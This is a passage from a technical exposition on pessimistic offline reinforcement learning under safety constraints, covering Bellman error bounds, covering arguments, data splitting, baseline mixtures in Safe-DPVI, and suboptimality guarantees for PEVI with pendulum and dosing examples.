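where "clip" keeps the result between 0 and the largest possible value. A function of this kind depends on a vector $w$ of $d$ numbers, a matrix $\Sigma$ of $d^2$ numbers and a multiplier $b$. If two sets of parameters give nearly the same score to every action, their maxima are also close, because

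$$\big|\max_af(a)-\max_ag(a)\big|\le\max_a|f(a)-g(a)|.$$

A fine enough grid over the parameters is therefore also a cover of the value functions. Its size satisfies

$$\ln N_\varepsilon\le d\ln\Big(1+\frac{4R}{\varepsilon}\Big)+d^2\ln\Big(1+\frac{8\sqrt d\,b_{\max}^2}{\varepsilon^2\lambda}\Big),$$

where $R$ limits the length of $w$ and $b_{\max}$ limits the multiplier.

The proof then replaces $\hat V_{h+1}$ with the nearest member of the cover. This changes each noise term by at most $2\varepsilon$. For the members themselves, the fixed-function inequality holds with $\delta$ divided by $HN_\varepsilon$, which covers all of them at all $H$ steps. Together these give

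$$\Big\|\sum_k\phi_k\varepsilon_k(\hat V_{h+1})\Big\|^2_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}\le 2H^2\Big(2\ln\frac{HN_\varepsilon}{\delta}+d\ln(1+K/\lambda)\Big)+\frac{8\varepsilon^2K^2}{\lambda}.$$

A finer cover reduces the last term but enlarges $N_\varepsilon$. Jin and colleagues set $\varepsilon=dH/K$ and $\lambda=1$, which makes the last term $8d^2H^2$. The largest part of the rest is $4H^2\ln N_\varepsilon$, which is $d^2H^2$ times a logarithm. Taking the square root gives a multiple of $dH$. The penalty in the regression adds a bias of at most $H\sqrt d$, which is smaller. The resulting Bellman quantifier, in the form that Amani and Yang use, is

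$$B'_h(s,a)=\beta'\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\qquad\beta'=c\,dH\sqrt{\ln(dK/\delta)},$$

where $c$ is a constant that does not depend on the problem.

This is circular, because $\beta'$ is one of the parameters to cover, so a larger $\beta'$ requires a larger cover. But $\ln N_\varepsilon$ grows only logarithmically with $\beta'$, so a large enough $c$ absorbs the increase. Jin and colleagues also have $\ln(2dHK/\delta)$ under the root, while the other paper leaves out $H$. The constant can absorb this small difference too, unless $H$ exceeds $dK/\delta$.

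The cost multiplier $\beta$ grows with $\sqrt d$, but the Bellman backup multiplier $\beta'$ grows with $d$. The additional $\sqrt d$ comes from the $d^2$ entries of $\Sigma$, which enter the value function only because the agent subtracts an error bound from its estimates. Without that subtraction, $\ln N_\varepsilon$ would be of order $d$ and $\beta'$ of order $\sqrt d\,H$. Subtracting an error bound at later steps therefore makes the error at earlier steps harder to bound.

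At the pendulum's settings ($d=750$, $H=100$, $K=100{,}000$, $\delta=0.01$), $\beta'$ is about $358{,}000\,c$, and Jin and colleagues' proof takes $c$ to be at least 1. Recorded rewards are at most about 1, so the regression's prediction at the last step is at most about $\sqrt K\approx316$ times the square-root factor in $B'_h$, while the bound is at least 358,000 times that factor. The agent would therefore cut every estimate at the last step to zero, then do the same at each earlier step, and have no basis for preferring one push to another. Amani and Yang report $\delta$, $\sigma$ and $\lambda$ but not $c$. Their good returns suggest that they used a multiplier far smaller than the proof allows.

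### Giving each step its own trajectories

Another remedy avoids the covering argument by removing the dependence. The agent divides the $K$ trajectories into $H$ equal folds and uses a separate fold for the value regression at each step. It builds $\hat V_{h+1}$ only from the folds for later steps, so $\hat V_{h+1}$ is a fixed function with respect to the fold for step $h$, and the inequality for fixed functions applies directly. The multiplier drops to order $\sqrt d\,H$.

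Alternating between two halves of the data would not be enough. If step $h$ used the first half and step $h+1$ the second, step $h+2$ would use the first half again, so $\hat V_{h+1}$ would depend on the first half through $\hat V_{h+2}$.

The order of the folds matters if the clinicians changed their habits in response to earlier results. Jin and colleagues assign the earliest trajectories to the last step and work forward in time as the algorithm works backward through the episode. The agent then bases $\hat V_{h+1}$ only on patients treated before the first one in the fold for step $h$. (Their pseudocode splits the trajectories at random, which is fine if they are independent.)

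The price is that each regression has only $K/H$ trajectories. Error bounds shrink with the square root of the number of records, so, ignoring constants and logarithms, the widths compare as

$$\underbrace{\frac{dH}{\sqrt K}}_{\text{cover}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{\sqrt d\,H}{\sqrt{K/H}}}_{\text{split}}=\sqrt{\frac Hd}\cdot\frac{dH}{\sqrt K}.$$

Splitting tightens the bound when $H$ is smaller than $d$. In the 24-hour dosing task, it roughly halves the bound with 100 features but widens it by about 55 percent with 10.

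This comparison assumes that a fold covers the relevant actions about as well as the full dataset does. This assumption can fail for rare actions. If a dose appears 20 times in the record at a given hour, and the agent divides the trajectories at random among 24 folds, the fold for that hour has a 43 percent chance of containing none of the 20.

The comparison also changes when the agent uses a plain table, because it can then use the count-based bound and cover the values of the 50 states directly. The table below applies the formulas to the pendulum's settings, for a state-action pair that appears at the first step of every trajectory. It assumes recorded rewards between 0 and 1, so no value can exceed 100.

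| Method | Records used | Bellman bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula, cover of parameters ($c=1$) | 100,000 | 1,131 |
| Linear formula, split data | 1,000 | 314 |
| Counts, cover of state values | 100,000 | 4.2 |
| Counts, split data | 1,000 | 9.1 |

Splitting the data narrows the linear bound, but not enough to make it useful. It widens the count-based bound, because covering the values of 50 states multiplies the term under the square root by about 20, while using a hundredth of the data multiplies it by 100. Counts with a cover of the state values are therefore the better choice for a plain table with few states. Splitting is more attractive when there are many features and the episode is short.

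### Using the variance of the next value

All of these bounds treat the next value as if it could swing across the whole range from 0 to $H$. Usually it varies much less. If nearly all patients who receive a dose move to states of similar value, a few records are enough to estimate its backup well. *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation* (2022) builds this into an algorithm called variance-aware pessimistic value iteration. The variance of the next value is

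$$\mathrm{Var}_h(V)(s,a)=\mathbb E[V(s')^2\mid s,a]-\big(\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a]\big)^2.$$

In a linear MDP both expectations are linear in the features, so ridge regression can estimate each of them. The algorithm does this on a second, independent dataset from the same behaviour policy. An agent can then use the resulting variance estimates to give noisy transitions less weight in the main regression, much as Bernstein's inequality gives a narrower bound for costs that vary little.

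A standard identity equates the variance of a fixed policy's total return with the sum over steps of the expected variance that each step contributes. The return lies between 0 and $H$, so its variance is at most $H^2/4$. The average contribution per step is therefore at most $H/4$, whereas a bound based on the range alone must allow for $H^2/4$ at every step. For $H=100$, using the variance reduces the typical standard deviation per step from 50 to 5. If the agent has to split the first dataset to get the second, using half for each widens the bound by a factor of $\sqrt2$, which is small compared with a possible gain of $\sqrt H$. But weighting does not remove the dependence between $\hat V_{h+1}$ and the data, so the agent must still handle it.

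### Beyond a fixed list of features

Jin and colleagues introduce data splitting mainly for kernel regression, where the class of value functions can be too large for a useful cover. After splitting, the multiplier depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues decline, which is roughly a measure of how many features the kernel effectively uses. If only $m$ eigenvalues are nonzero, the multiplier is of order $H\sqrt m$, as in a linear MDP with $m$ features. If they decline exponentially, it is $H$ times a power of a logarithm. If the $j$-th eigenvalue declines only like $j^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma>1$, the multiplier contains the factor

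$$\Big(\frac KH\Big)^{\frac{p+1}{2(\gamma+p)}},$$

where $p$ is the number of input variables, so it keeps growing as data arrive. With two inputs and $\gamma=5$, a hundred times as much data multiplies this factor by 2.7. At an input that the data keep covering, the other part of the bound shrinks by a factor of 10, for a net improvement of about 3.7.

These results need a stronger assumption than the kernel bound on costs, which needed a limit on the norm of one function, the true cost. Here the backup of every bounded value function must have a norm of at most $H$ times a known constant. A linear MDP guarantees this because the weight vector of any backup has length at most $H\sqrt d$. For a general kernel, someone has to supply the constant, as with the limit on the cost's norm.

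### What a safety constraint adds

In PEVI, $\hat V_{h+1}(s)$ is a maximum over all actions. In Safe-DPVI, it is a maximum over the policies that pass the cost test, which uses cost estimates from the same data. The inequality for maxima above assumes that both maxima are taken over the same set. Two value functions with identical scores for every action can still differ greatly if one maximum includes an action that the other excludes.

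*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as an error in the analysis of an online algorithm that Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang published in 2021. That analysis used a covering lemma for unconstrained learning, and the 2025 paper concludes that its proof is incorrect. The 2025 paper does not discuss Safe-DPVI, but the offline paper takes the same step. Its Lemma 3 cites PEVI's result for $B'_h$ without an argument about the changing set.

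Roknilamouki and colleagues repair this by comparing the two value functions through a third, which scores actions as the first does and permits the same actions as the second. The old inequality applies to the second and third because they share a permitted set. The first and third differ only in which actions they permit. To compare them, the researchers assume that each state has a known action with zero cost, and that the available feature vectors are "star-convex" around it, meaning that every point on the straight line from the safe action's features to another action's features also belongs to some action. If an action passes the first cost test and the parameters of the two tests differ by $\Delta$, then moving its features a fraction $\Delta/(\tau+\Delta)$ of the way toward the safe action's features is enough to pass the second test. This changes the value by at most an amount proportional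 to $\Delta/\tau$.

So a small change in the cost parameters again causes a small change in value, and a finite grid works. The grid now has to include the cost parameters, which roughly doubles $\ln N_\varepsilon$, and its spacing has to shrink in proportion to $\tau$. The corrected multiplier is

$$c\,dH\sqrt{\ln\frac{dK}{\tau\delta}}.$$

With the pendulum's settings and a limit of 0.01, the new factor in the logarithm increases the multiplier by about 10 percent if $c$ stays the same, so the correction matters more for the proof than for the size of the bound.

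Without star-convexity the argument can break down. Roknilamouki and colleagues give an example in which an action is a number in $[0,\tfrac13]$ or $[\tfrac23,1]$, larger numbers are worth more, and the cost of action $a$ in state $s$ is $gsa$ for an unknown $g$. Let the cost limit be $\tfrac23$ and the states be $1,2,3,\dots$ If $g=1/j$, the best permitted action in state $j$ is $\tfrac23$. For any larger value $g=1/i$, with $i<j$, the limit permits only actions below $\tfrac23$ in state $j$, so the best one is at most $\tfrac13$. Each state therefore adds a value function that differs from each of the others by at least $\tfrac13$ somewhere, and a cover with $\varepsilon<\tfrac16$ needs at least as many members as there are states. Roknilamouki and colleagues describe this as prohibitive for very large state spaces, but bounds depend on the logarithm of the cover's size, which is only about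 14 for a million members. The problem is serious when the number of states is infinite, because then no finite cover exists for such $\varepsilon$.

### Does the repair work for Safe-DPVI?

Safe-DPVI seems at first to avoid such gaps, because it chooses probability distributions over actions and can mix any distribution with the baseline policy by following the baseline some of the time. A car at a junction may have no safe action between waiting and accelerating hard, but it can choose between those two at random.

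The difficulty arises because Amani and Yang add the baseline to the permitted set by hand, whether or not it passes the cost test. Suppose the only options in a patient's state are a low dose, which is the baseline, and a strong dose. The low dose is rare in the data for this state, so the upper bound on its risk is 1.5 percent, even though its true risk is known to be 0.2 percent. If the upper bound on the strong dose is 1.001 percent, every mixture fails the 1 percent limit, and only the baseline remains. If that bound falls to 0.999 percent, the strong dose passes. A tiny change in one cost estimate may then make the estimated value of the state jump from, say, 5 to 12. This is the same kind of jump as in the example with the gap, so the covering argument does not work as it stands. The proof of $B'_h$ is therefore incomplete, though the formula itself may still be correct.

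Roknilamouki and colleagues avoid such jumps by measuring every action's features relative to those of the known safe action, so that the uncertainty about the safe action is zero. Safe-DPVI could do the same, since it knows the baseline's expected cost $\tau_h(s)$. It would estimate only how much a policy's cost differs from the baseline's. The baseline would then always pass the test by the full safety margin, and the argument about moving back toward a safe choice would work with $\tau-\tau_h(s)$ in place of $\tau$. The tabular case needs no repair, because a cover of all possible state values includes $\hat V_{h+1}$ no matter how the agent computed it.

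Data splitting also avoids the problem, but only if the agent splits the cost data too. Safe-DPVI fits its costs on all $K$ trajectories. If it split only the value regressions, $\hat V_{h+1}$ would still depend on the fold for step $h$, because the costs recorded in that fold would affect which policies are permitted at later steps. The agent could fit the costs at each step on the folds for that step and all later ones. The first hour of the dosing task would then keep all the cost data, but the last hour would have only a twenty-fourth of it, making its cost bound almost five times as wide. The agent could instead reserve half the trajectories for costs and divide the other half into folds for values, which would widen the cost bound by about 41 percent at every hour.

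The cost bound needs none of this, because its regression target contains no learned function. $B_h$ is therefore valid on the full dataset, and an error in the proof of $B'_h$ would affect only the guarantee on return. Splitting the cost data makes the bound on values valid, but it also widens the safety bound, which leaves the agent fewer policies to choose from.

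## Which policies do the cost bounds allow?

Once the agent has a cost estimate and an error bound for every action, it can work out what it may do in each state. Let $u_h(s,a)=\hat C_h(s,a)+B_h(s,a)$ be the highest cost that the bound permits. Amani and Yang allow these distributions over actions:

$$\hat\Gamma_h(s)=\{\pi^0_h(\cdot\mid s)\}\,\cup\,\{\theta:\ \mathbb E_{a\sim\theta}[u_h(s,a)]\le\tau\}.$$

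A policy is in the pessimistic safe set if it uses a distribution from $\hat\Gamma_h(s)$ at every state $s$ and step $h$. The agent chooses separately for each state, so it can follow the baseline for some patients and depart from it for others.

Every policy in the set is safe when the cost bound holds. The baseline is safe by assumption, and any other permitted distribution has a true expected cost of at most $\mathbb E_\theta[u_h]$, which is within the limit. Because the bound holds jointly over all states, actions and steps with probability at least $1-\delta$, all policies in the set are simultaneously safe with at least that probability. The agent can therefore search the set for the policy with the best estimated value without weakening the guarantee.

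If $u_h(s,a)$ exceeds $\tau$ for every dose, only the baseline is allowed. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) similarly uses a known safe policy, but with a budget on total cost. Its agent switches to the safe policy when the cost so far plus a pessimistic estimate of future cost reaches the budget.

### How much the set leaves out

When the cost bound holds, $u_h$ is at most $C_h+2B_h$, which limits how many safe distributions the agent rejects:

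$$\{\theta:\mathbb E_\theta[C_h]\le\tau-2\,\mathbb E_\theta[B_h]\}\ \subseteq\ \hat\Gamma_h(s)\ \subseteq\ \{\theta:\mathbb E_\theta[C_h]\le\tau\}.$$

The agent accepts everything in the first set and nothing outside the last. Amani and Yang call the pessimistic set an "inner approximation" of the true safe set. The factor of 2 arises in the worst case, when the estimate is already too high by $B_h$ before the agent adds its allowance of $B_h$. If the estimate is exact, only the allowance remains.

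The gap depends only on the bounds for the actions that $\theta$ uses. Having very few records of a strong dose doesn't affect whether the agent accepts a policy that never gives that dose.

For a single action, acceptance is certain once $B_h$ is at most half the distance between the action's true cost and the limit. With Hoeffding's bound for one cell of the table, this takes

$$n\ge\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{(\tau-C)^2}$$

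records. In the dosing task, with a 1 percent limit and 95 percent confidence, that is about 115,000 records for a dose with a true risk of 0.2 percent and 7.4 million for one with a risk of 0.9 percent. The empirical Bernstein bound needs far fewer for the safer dose, since its typical width at 10,000 cases is 0.23 percentage points and the dose needs 0.4. But no amount of data guarantees acceptance of an action whose true cost is exactly $\tau$.

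### What the baseline should cost in a mixture

The definition of $\hat\Gamma_h(s)$ applies the upper bound $u_h$ to every action, including the ones the baseline takes. This is needlessly conservative, because the agent already knows the baseline's expected cost. It also leaves a gap in the proof of Amani and Yang's guarantee on return. That proof mixes the best safe policy with the baseline and uses the known cost $\tau_h(s)$ for the baseline's share. The definition instead uses $\mathbb E_{\pi^0}[u_h]$, which is at least $\tau_h(s)$ whenever the bound holds and may exceed $\tau$. So the proof can rely on a mixture that the algorithm would reject.

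The simplest repair is to enlarge the set. Treat "follow the baseline" as one more option, with a known cost and no error bound, and allow every mixture

$$(1-q)\,\pi^0_h+q\,\theta\quad\text{with}\quad(1-q)\,\tau_h(s)+q\,\mathbb E_\theta[u_h]\le\tau,\qquad 0\le q\le1.$$

The safety proof still holds because the left side is at least the mixture's true expected cost. The new set contains everything in the old set, since $q$ can be 0 or 1. A mixture with a small enough $q$ now always satisfies the constraint, which removes the sudden jumps in value that made the covering argument fail for Safe-DPVI.

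In a linear MDP, the agent can use the baseline's known cost to narrow the error bounds on other actions' costs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) splits each feature vector into a part along the baseline's features and a part perpendicular to them. The cost of the first part follows from the known cost, so the agent needs an error bound only for the second. Suppose the baseline has features $(1,0)$, and with $\lambda=1$ the data contain four records of it and 10,000 of an action with features $(0,1)$. For a dose with features $(0.8,0.6)$, the ordinary bound is $0.36\beta$. Knowing the baseline's cost reduces it to $0.006\beta$. The reduction is this large because the baseline is rare in these data. If the clinicians had used it 10,000 times, the ordinary bound would already be $0.01\beta$, and knowing the baseline's cost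 would narrow it by only about 40 percent.

### The best permitted mixture

A distribution over three options is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for always choosing one option. For any number of options, the corresponding shape is called a simplex. The cost condition is linear in the probabilities, so the permitted distributions lie on one side of a flat cut through the simplex. The estimated value of a distribution, $\mathbb E_\theta[\hat Q_h]$, is also linear. Finding the best permitted distribution is therefore a linear program, which has a solution at a corner of the permitted region.

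Each of those corners is either an original corner or a point where the cut crosses an edge. An edge joins two original corners, so the best choice needs to mix at most two options. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) proves this differently for bandits, which are decision problems with no changing state. With $m$ separate cost limits, the best choice needs to mix at most $m+1$ actions.

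If one option has an upper cost $u_1$ below the limit and the other an upper cost $u_2$ above it, the largest permitted probability of the second is

$$\frac{\tau-u_1}{u_2-u_1}.$$

(Pacchiano and colleagues state this correctly but swap the two probabilities later in their proof. A program that used the swapped version could exceed the limit.) The agent can then compare each option and each pair of options without a general-purpose solver. The pendulum has 16 options, 15 pushes and the baseline, so there are at most 136 candidates per state and step.

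The flat cut comes from averaging the separate bounds $B_h(s,a)$. In a linear MDP this is more cautious than necessary, because one set of weights determines all the costs, and those weights usually can't be at their worst for every action at once. The bound can instead use the mixture's average features:

$$\beta\,\big\|\mathbb E_\theta[\phi(s,a)]\big\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}\le\mathbb E_\theta[B_h(s,a)].$$

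For an even mixture of two actions with separate one-hot features and equal counts, the left side is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt2$. This tighter test makes the cut curved, so the best choice may involve more than two actions. Pacchiano and colleagues use the test in their linear algorithm and describe their optimisation problem as challenging. Safe-DPVI's version would be manageable with finitely many actions, because a linear objective with this constraint gives a second-order cone program, which standard solvers handle.

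### An example with two actions

In an example with one state, one step and a cost limit of $\tau=0.2$, the baseline action has a known cost of 0.1 and a reward of 0.4. A second action has a true cost of 0.2 and a reward of 1. If both costs were known, the optimal policy would always take the second action, since its cost just meets the limit.

Now suppose the agent has $n$ recorded costs of the second action, and their average happens to be exactly 0.2. Hoeffding's inequality with $\delta=0.05$ gives the bound $B$. The largest permitted probability of the second action is

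$$q=\frac{0.2-0.1}{(0.2+B)-0.1}=\frac{0.1}{0.1+B}.$$

| Records $n$ | Bound $B$ | Upper cost of second action | Largest probability $q$ | True expected cost of mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.336 | 0.42 | 0.142 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.243 | 0.70 | 0.170 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.214 | 0.88 | 0.188 |

The mixture always costs less than the limit, so the agent gives up some reward even though its cost estimate is exactly right.

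These probabilities assume that the agent uses the baseline's known cost. Under Amani and Yang's original definition, the agent also adds an error bound to the baseline's cost. If it has $n$ records of each action, both averages are exact, and it splits $\delta$ between them, then at $n = 100$ the upper costs are 0.248 and 0.348, so no mixture passes and only the baseline remains. The largest probability is 0.53 with 1,000 records of each action and 0.85 with 10,000.

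An agent restricted to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, would have to keep the baseline at every sample size in the table. The second action's upper cost is $0.2+B$, which stays above 0.2 however much data arrives. Even if the recorded average is not exact, the upper cost is at least the true cost of 0.2 whenever the bound holds. The agent could therefore accept the second action only if the recorded average were too low by at least $B$, which happens in at most 2.5 percent of datasets.

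The example is extreme because the true cost equals the limit. If the true cost were 0.19 and the bound held, the agent would be sure to accept the action on its own after about 73,800 records. Even then, a deterministic policy can't use the action until it is accepted on its own, while a randomised policy can use it part of the time from the start.

Pacchiano and colleagues simulated a case like this with an agent that learned as it acted. The best action had a cost of 0.2, equal to the limit, and the known safe choice was an action with zero cost. Averaged over ten runs, the agent stayed within the limit and its reward approached that of the best safe policy.

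A policy doesn't need to randomise if the actions themselves can be blended. Suppose an intermediate dose has features 42 percent of the way from the baseline's to the second action's. In a linear model where the baseline's cost is known, this dose has the same upper cost as the mixture in the first row of the table, so a deterministic policy could give it to every patient. The 2021 algorithm of Amani and colleagues has a deterministic version that limits the cost of each action it takes, but it requires such intermediate actions to be available.

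### What randomising assumes

Mixing is safe only in the sense that the limit applies to the policy's expected cost before it picks an action. With 100 records, that expected cost is 0.142 in the example, but it rises to 0.2 once the policy has picked the second action. That is still within the limit here, but the agent's data are consistent with the second action costing as much as 0.336, and the cost test would accept the same mixture even if that were the true cost.

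A limit on every single action would rule this out. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, study both kinds of limit and argue that the stricter one often makes policies overly conservative. They also point out that an agent learning by trial and error among unrelated actions cannot meet the stricter limit and still make progress, because it can learn an action's cost only by taking it, and the first attempt might break the limit. An agent with a fixed dataset doesn't face this obstacle, because someone else has already tried the actions, but it can still have too few records to show that any action except the baseline meets the limit.

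The expected-cost limit is more permissive than it may seem. Costs never exceed 1, so even an action with no records has an upper cost of at most 1. In the two-action example, the agent could take such an action with probability

$$\frac{0.2-0.1}{1-0.1}\approx0.11.$$

The cost bound never rules out an action completely if it uses the baseline's known cost for policies that mix the baseline with other actions. Such a policy could take an action with some small probability even if the action were certain to cause an incident. In the dosing task, where the limit is 1 percent and the baseline's risk is 0.2 percent, that probability is 0.8 percent, or about one patient in 125.

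In Safe-DPVI, pessimism about values discourages the agent from using this allowance on untested doses. If nothing is known about a dose, the lower bound on its value is zero, so the agent prefers any better-documented option with a positive lower bound. But when the value bounds are so wide that every option has a lower bound of zero, the algorithm has no rule for breaking the tie. A sensible addition would be to choose the baseline. A designer who finds occasional high risks unacceptable could also set a ceiling, say 5 percent, and remove every dose whose upper cost bound exceeds it before the agent looks for the best mixture. The problem would still be a linear program.

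Even a limit on each action's expected cost barely restricts how bad a single outcome can be. If the cost is the probability of an incident, limiting the expected cost is enough, because it limits how often incidents happen. But if the cost is, for example, the number of minutes a patient spends with low oxygen, two doses can have the same average cost while one occasionally causes a much longer period of low oxygen. *Safety by Design* (2026) therefore limits the realised cost (the cost that actually occurs) and lets the designer set the tolerated probability of exceeding the limit. In its model, the chosen action affects both the average cost and the size of the fluctuations around it, so an action with an acceptable average can still be too likely to exceed the limit.

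## How much return is lost to uncertainty about values alone?

If the agent may give any dose, it only has to find the policy with the highest return. The cost bounds then have no effect, and Safe-DPVI reduces to PEVI, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues. Any return that PEVI loses comes from errors in the estimated Bellman backups.

### Pessimistic value iteration

PEVI sets the value after the last step to zero and works backward. At step $h$ it estimates the backup of $\hat V_{h+1}$, subtracts the Bellman quantifier and truncates the result:

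$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\min\big\{(\hat{\mathcal T}_h\hat V_{h+1})(s,a)-B'_h(s,a),\;H-h+1\big\}^+.$$

The plus sign replaces negative numbers with zero, and $H-h+1$ is the most reward the remaining steps can bring. In each state, PEVI picks the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$. That value becomes $\hat V_h(s)$, which PEVI backs up at step $h-1$.

Algorithms that explore usually add such a bound instead of subtracting it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that overrating a little-known action is useful when the agent can try it and learn from the result, which an agent with a fixed dataset can't do.

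### Three sources of lost return

Let $\hat\pi$ be the learned policy, and let

$$\iota_h(s,a)=(\mathcal T_h\hat V_{h+1})(s,a)-\hat Q_h(s,a)$$

be the amount by which the agent's estimate falls short of the true backup. Along the path of $\hat\pi$, each $\hat V_h$ equals the expected reward plus the expected $\hat V_{h+1}$, minus the expected shortfall. Adding this up over all steps cancels the intermediate values and leaves

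$$\hat V_1(s)=V_1^{\hat\pi}(s)-\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h(s_h,a_h)].$$

The same sum along the path of the optimal policy $\pi^*$ has one more term, because $\pi^*$ may choose different actions from $\hat\pi$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives Jin and colleagues' decomposition of the suboptimality:

$$V_1^{\pi^*}(s)-V_1^{\hat\pi}(s)=\underbrace{-\sum_h\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h]}_{\text{spurious correlation}}+\underbrace{\sum_h\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\sum_h\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\langle\hat Q_h,\pi^*_h-\hat\pi_h\rangle\big]}_{\text{optimisation error}}.$$

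The angle brackets denote the average $\hat Q_h$ under $\pi^*_h$ minus the average under $\hat\pi_h$ in the same state. This difference is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ always takes the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$, so we can drop the optimisation error.

Without the subtraction, spurious correlation tends to make $\iota_h$ negative along the path of $\hat\pi$. Subtracting a valid $B'_h$ prevents this by keeping the estimate from exceeding the true backup. Truncation preserves this bound because the true backup lies between 0 and $H-h+1$. So $\iota_h\ge0$ for every state and action, and the spurious correlation term is at most zero.

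The subtraction does increase the intrinsic uncertainty. As with the cost bound, the error and the allowance for it can add up, so the shortfall can reach $2B'_h$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every starting state,

$$V_1^{\pi^*}(s)-V_1^{\hat\pi}(s)\le2\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[B'_h(s_h,a_h)\,\big|\,s_1=s\big].$$

### Why only the optimal policy's path counts

The bound has no error term for the path the learned policy follows. Since $\iota_h$ is never negative, $\hat V_1(s)\le V_1^{\hat\pi}(s)$, so the learned policy's expected return is at least what the agent predicts. The agent can lose return only by underestimating the value of $\pi^*$. If there are few records of some other dose, the agent gives it a lower estimated value and is less likely to choose it.

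In a tabular problem where each action leads to a known next state, the linear version of the bound becomes $2\beta'\sum_h1/\sqrt{N_h+\lambda}$, where $N_h$ counts the records of the optimal state and action at step $h$. Jin and colleagues call this an oracle property, because the guarantee depends on the optimal path even though the agent doesn't know that path. The records can come from different patients at different hours, so the learned policy can outperform the clinicians even if no patient in the dataset received the best dose all day.

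The same proof works with any other policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi^*$, which gives

$$V_1^{\pi^*}(s)-V_1^{\hat\pi}(s)\le\min_\pi\Big\{V_1^{\pi^*}(s)-V_1^\pi(s)+2\sum_h\mathbb E_\pi[B'_h]\Big\}.$$

If the best policy relies on a dose that clinicians almost never gave, the agent still has a useful guarantee relative to a slightly worse policy that the data cover well.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out a drawback of subtracting a bound at each state separately. Suppose that at some step $\pi^*$ is equally likely to meet the features $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0.6,-0.8)$, and that the data contain 10,000 records of $(1,0)$ and nothing in the second direction. With $\lambda=1$, PEVI's bound for that step is $0.8\beta'$. Other pessimistic methods bound a policy's total return instead, so they use only the average features, $(0.6,0)$, and the corresponding factor is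 0.006. An error in the second weight raises one value as much as it lowers the other, so it cancels out of the average. But these methods are harder to compute, since the agent must find the worst plausible value function for each policy it considers.

Even with excellent coverage, the guarantee can be too weak to use. For the pendulum, the tightest Bellman bound calculated earlier was 4.2, at the first step, for a state and action that appear in all 100,000 trajectories. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the reward still available. If the optimal state and action at every step were equally well recorded, the bounds would add up to about 210, and the guarantee, which is twice that sum, would limit the lost return to about 420. The total return can't exceed 100, so this limit doesn't exclude any possible loss.

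### An action tried once

Jin and colleagues illustrate spurious correlation with a one-step problem in which each recorded reward has normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1, so the average of $N$ recorded rewards has standard deviation $1/\sqrt N$.

For example, suppose the best of ten actions earns 1 on average and has 10,000 records, while the other nine earn 0 on average and have one record each. At least one of those nine records exceeds the best action's average in 79 percent of datasets. An agent that picks the action with the highest recorded average therefore loses an average of 0.79.

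A pessimistic agent with 95 percent confidence across all ten actions subtracts 3.46 from the estimated value of each action with a single record, but only 0.035 from the best action's average. It chooses the wrong action in fewer than one dataset in 10,000. It is guaranteed, at that confidence level, to lose at most 0.07, which is twice the amount subtracted from the best action's average.

### How much of the loss is unavoidable?

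Jin and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm, there is a linear MDP and a way of collecting data such that

$$\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\left[\frac{V_1^{\pi^*}(s)-V_1^{\hat\pi}(s)}{\sum_h\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\|\phi(s_h,a_h)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}\big]}\right]\ge c_0,$$

where $c_0$ is a positive constant and the outer expectation is over datasets. When its error bound holds, PEVI keeps the same ratio below $2\beta'$.

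The proof uses a problem in which the first action leads either to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, or to a bad state, which gives no reward. Two versions of the problem differ only in which of two actions is more likely to reach the good state. Suppose the probabilities are 52.5 and 50 percent, and the dataset has 100 records of each action. Then any rule the agent uses will pick the worse action in at least about 36 percent of datasets in at least one version. Each such mistake lowers expected return by $0.025(H-1)$.

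Jin and colleagues call PEVI minimax optimal (as good as possible in the worst case) up to factors of $d$ and $H$. For the pendulum, $dH$ is 75,000, so the theorem doesn't rule out an algorithm with a guarantee tens of thousands of times better.

Some of this gap comes from the lower bound. In the same example, let $n$ be the number of records for each of the two competing actions, and let a third action supply at least $H^2n$ more trajectories. These trajectories don't help identify the better of the two competing actions, but they cover both later states thoroughly. The denominator is then of order $1/\sqrt n$, while the unavoidable loss is of order $H/\sqrt n$. Their ratio is therefore of order $H$, which leaves a gap of order $d$ and a logarithm.

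### Does worst-case optimality favour pessimism?

A lower bound that applies to every algorithm doesn't show that PEVI beats the alternatives. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study one-step problems with a fixed number of records $n_i$ for each action. They compare rules that choose the action with the highest

$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

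where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average recorded reward. A negative $\alpha$ gives pessimism, zero gives plain averages, and a positive $\alpha$ gives optimism. In the worst case, every algorithm loses at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{\min_in_i}$. Xiao and colleagues prove that all three kinds of rule come within a logarithmic factor of this limit, provided $|\alpha|$ is no larger than the usual confidence width.

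The result makes sense because the action with the fewest records might be the best or the worst. The table gives the average loss in the ten-action example, first as described above and then with the record counts reversed.

| Actions with 10,000 records | Plain averages | Pessimism | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best action | 0.79 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| The nine others | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

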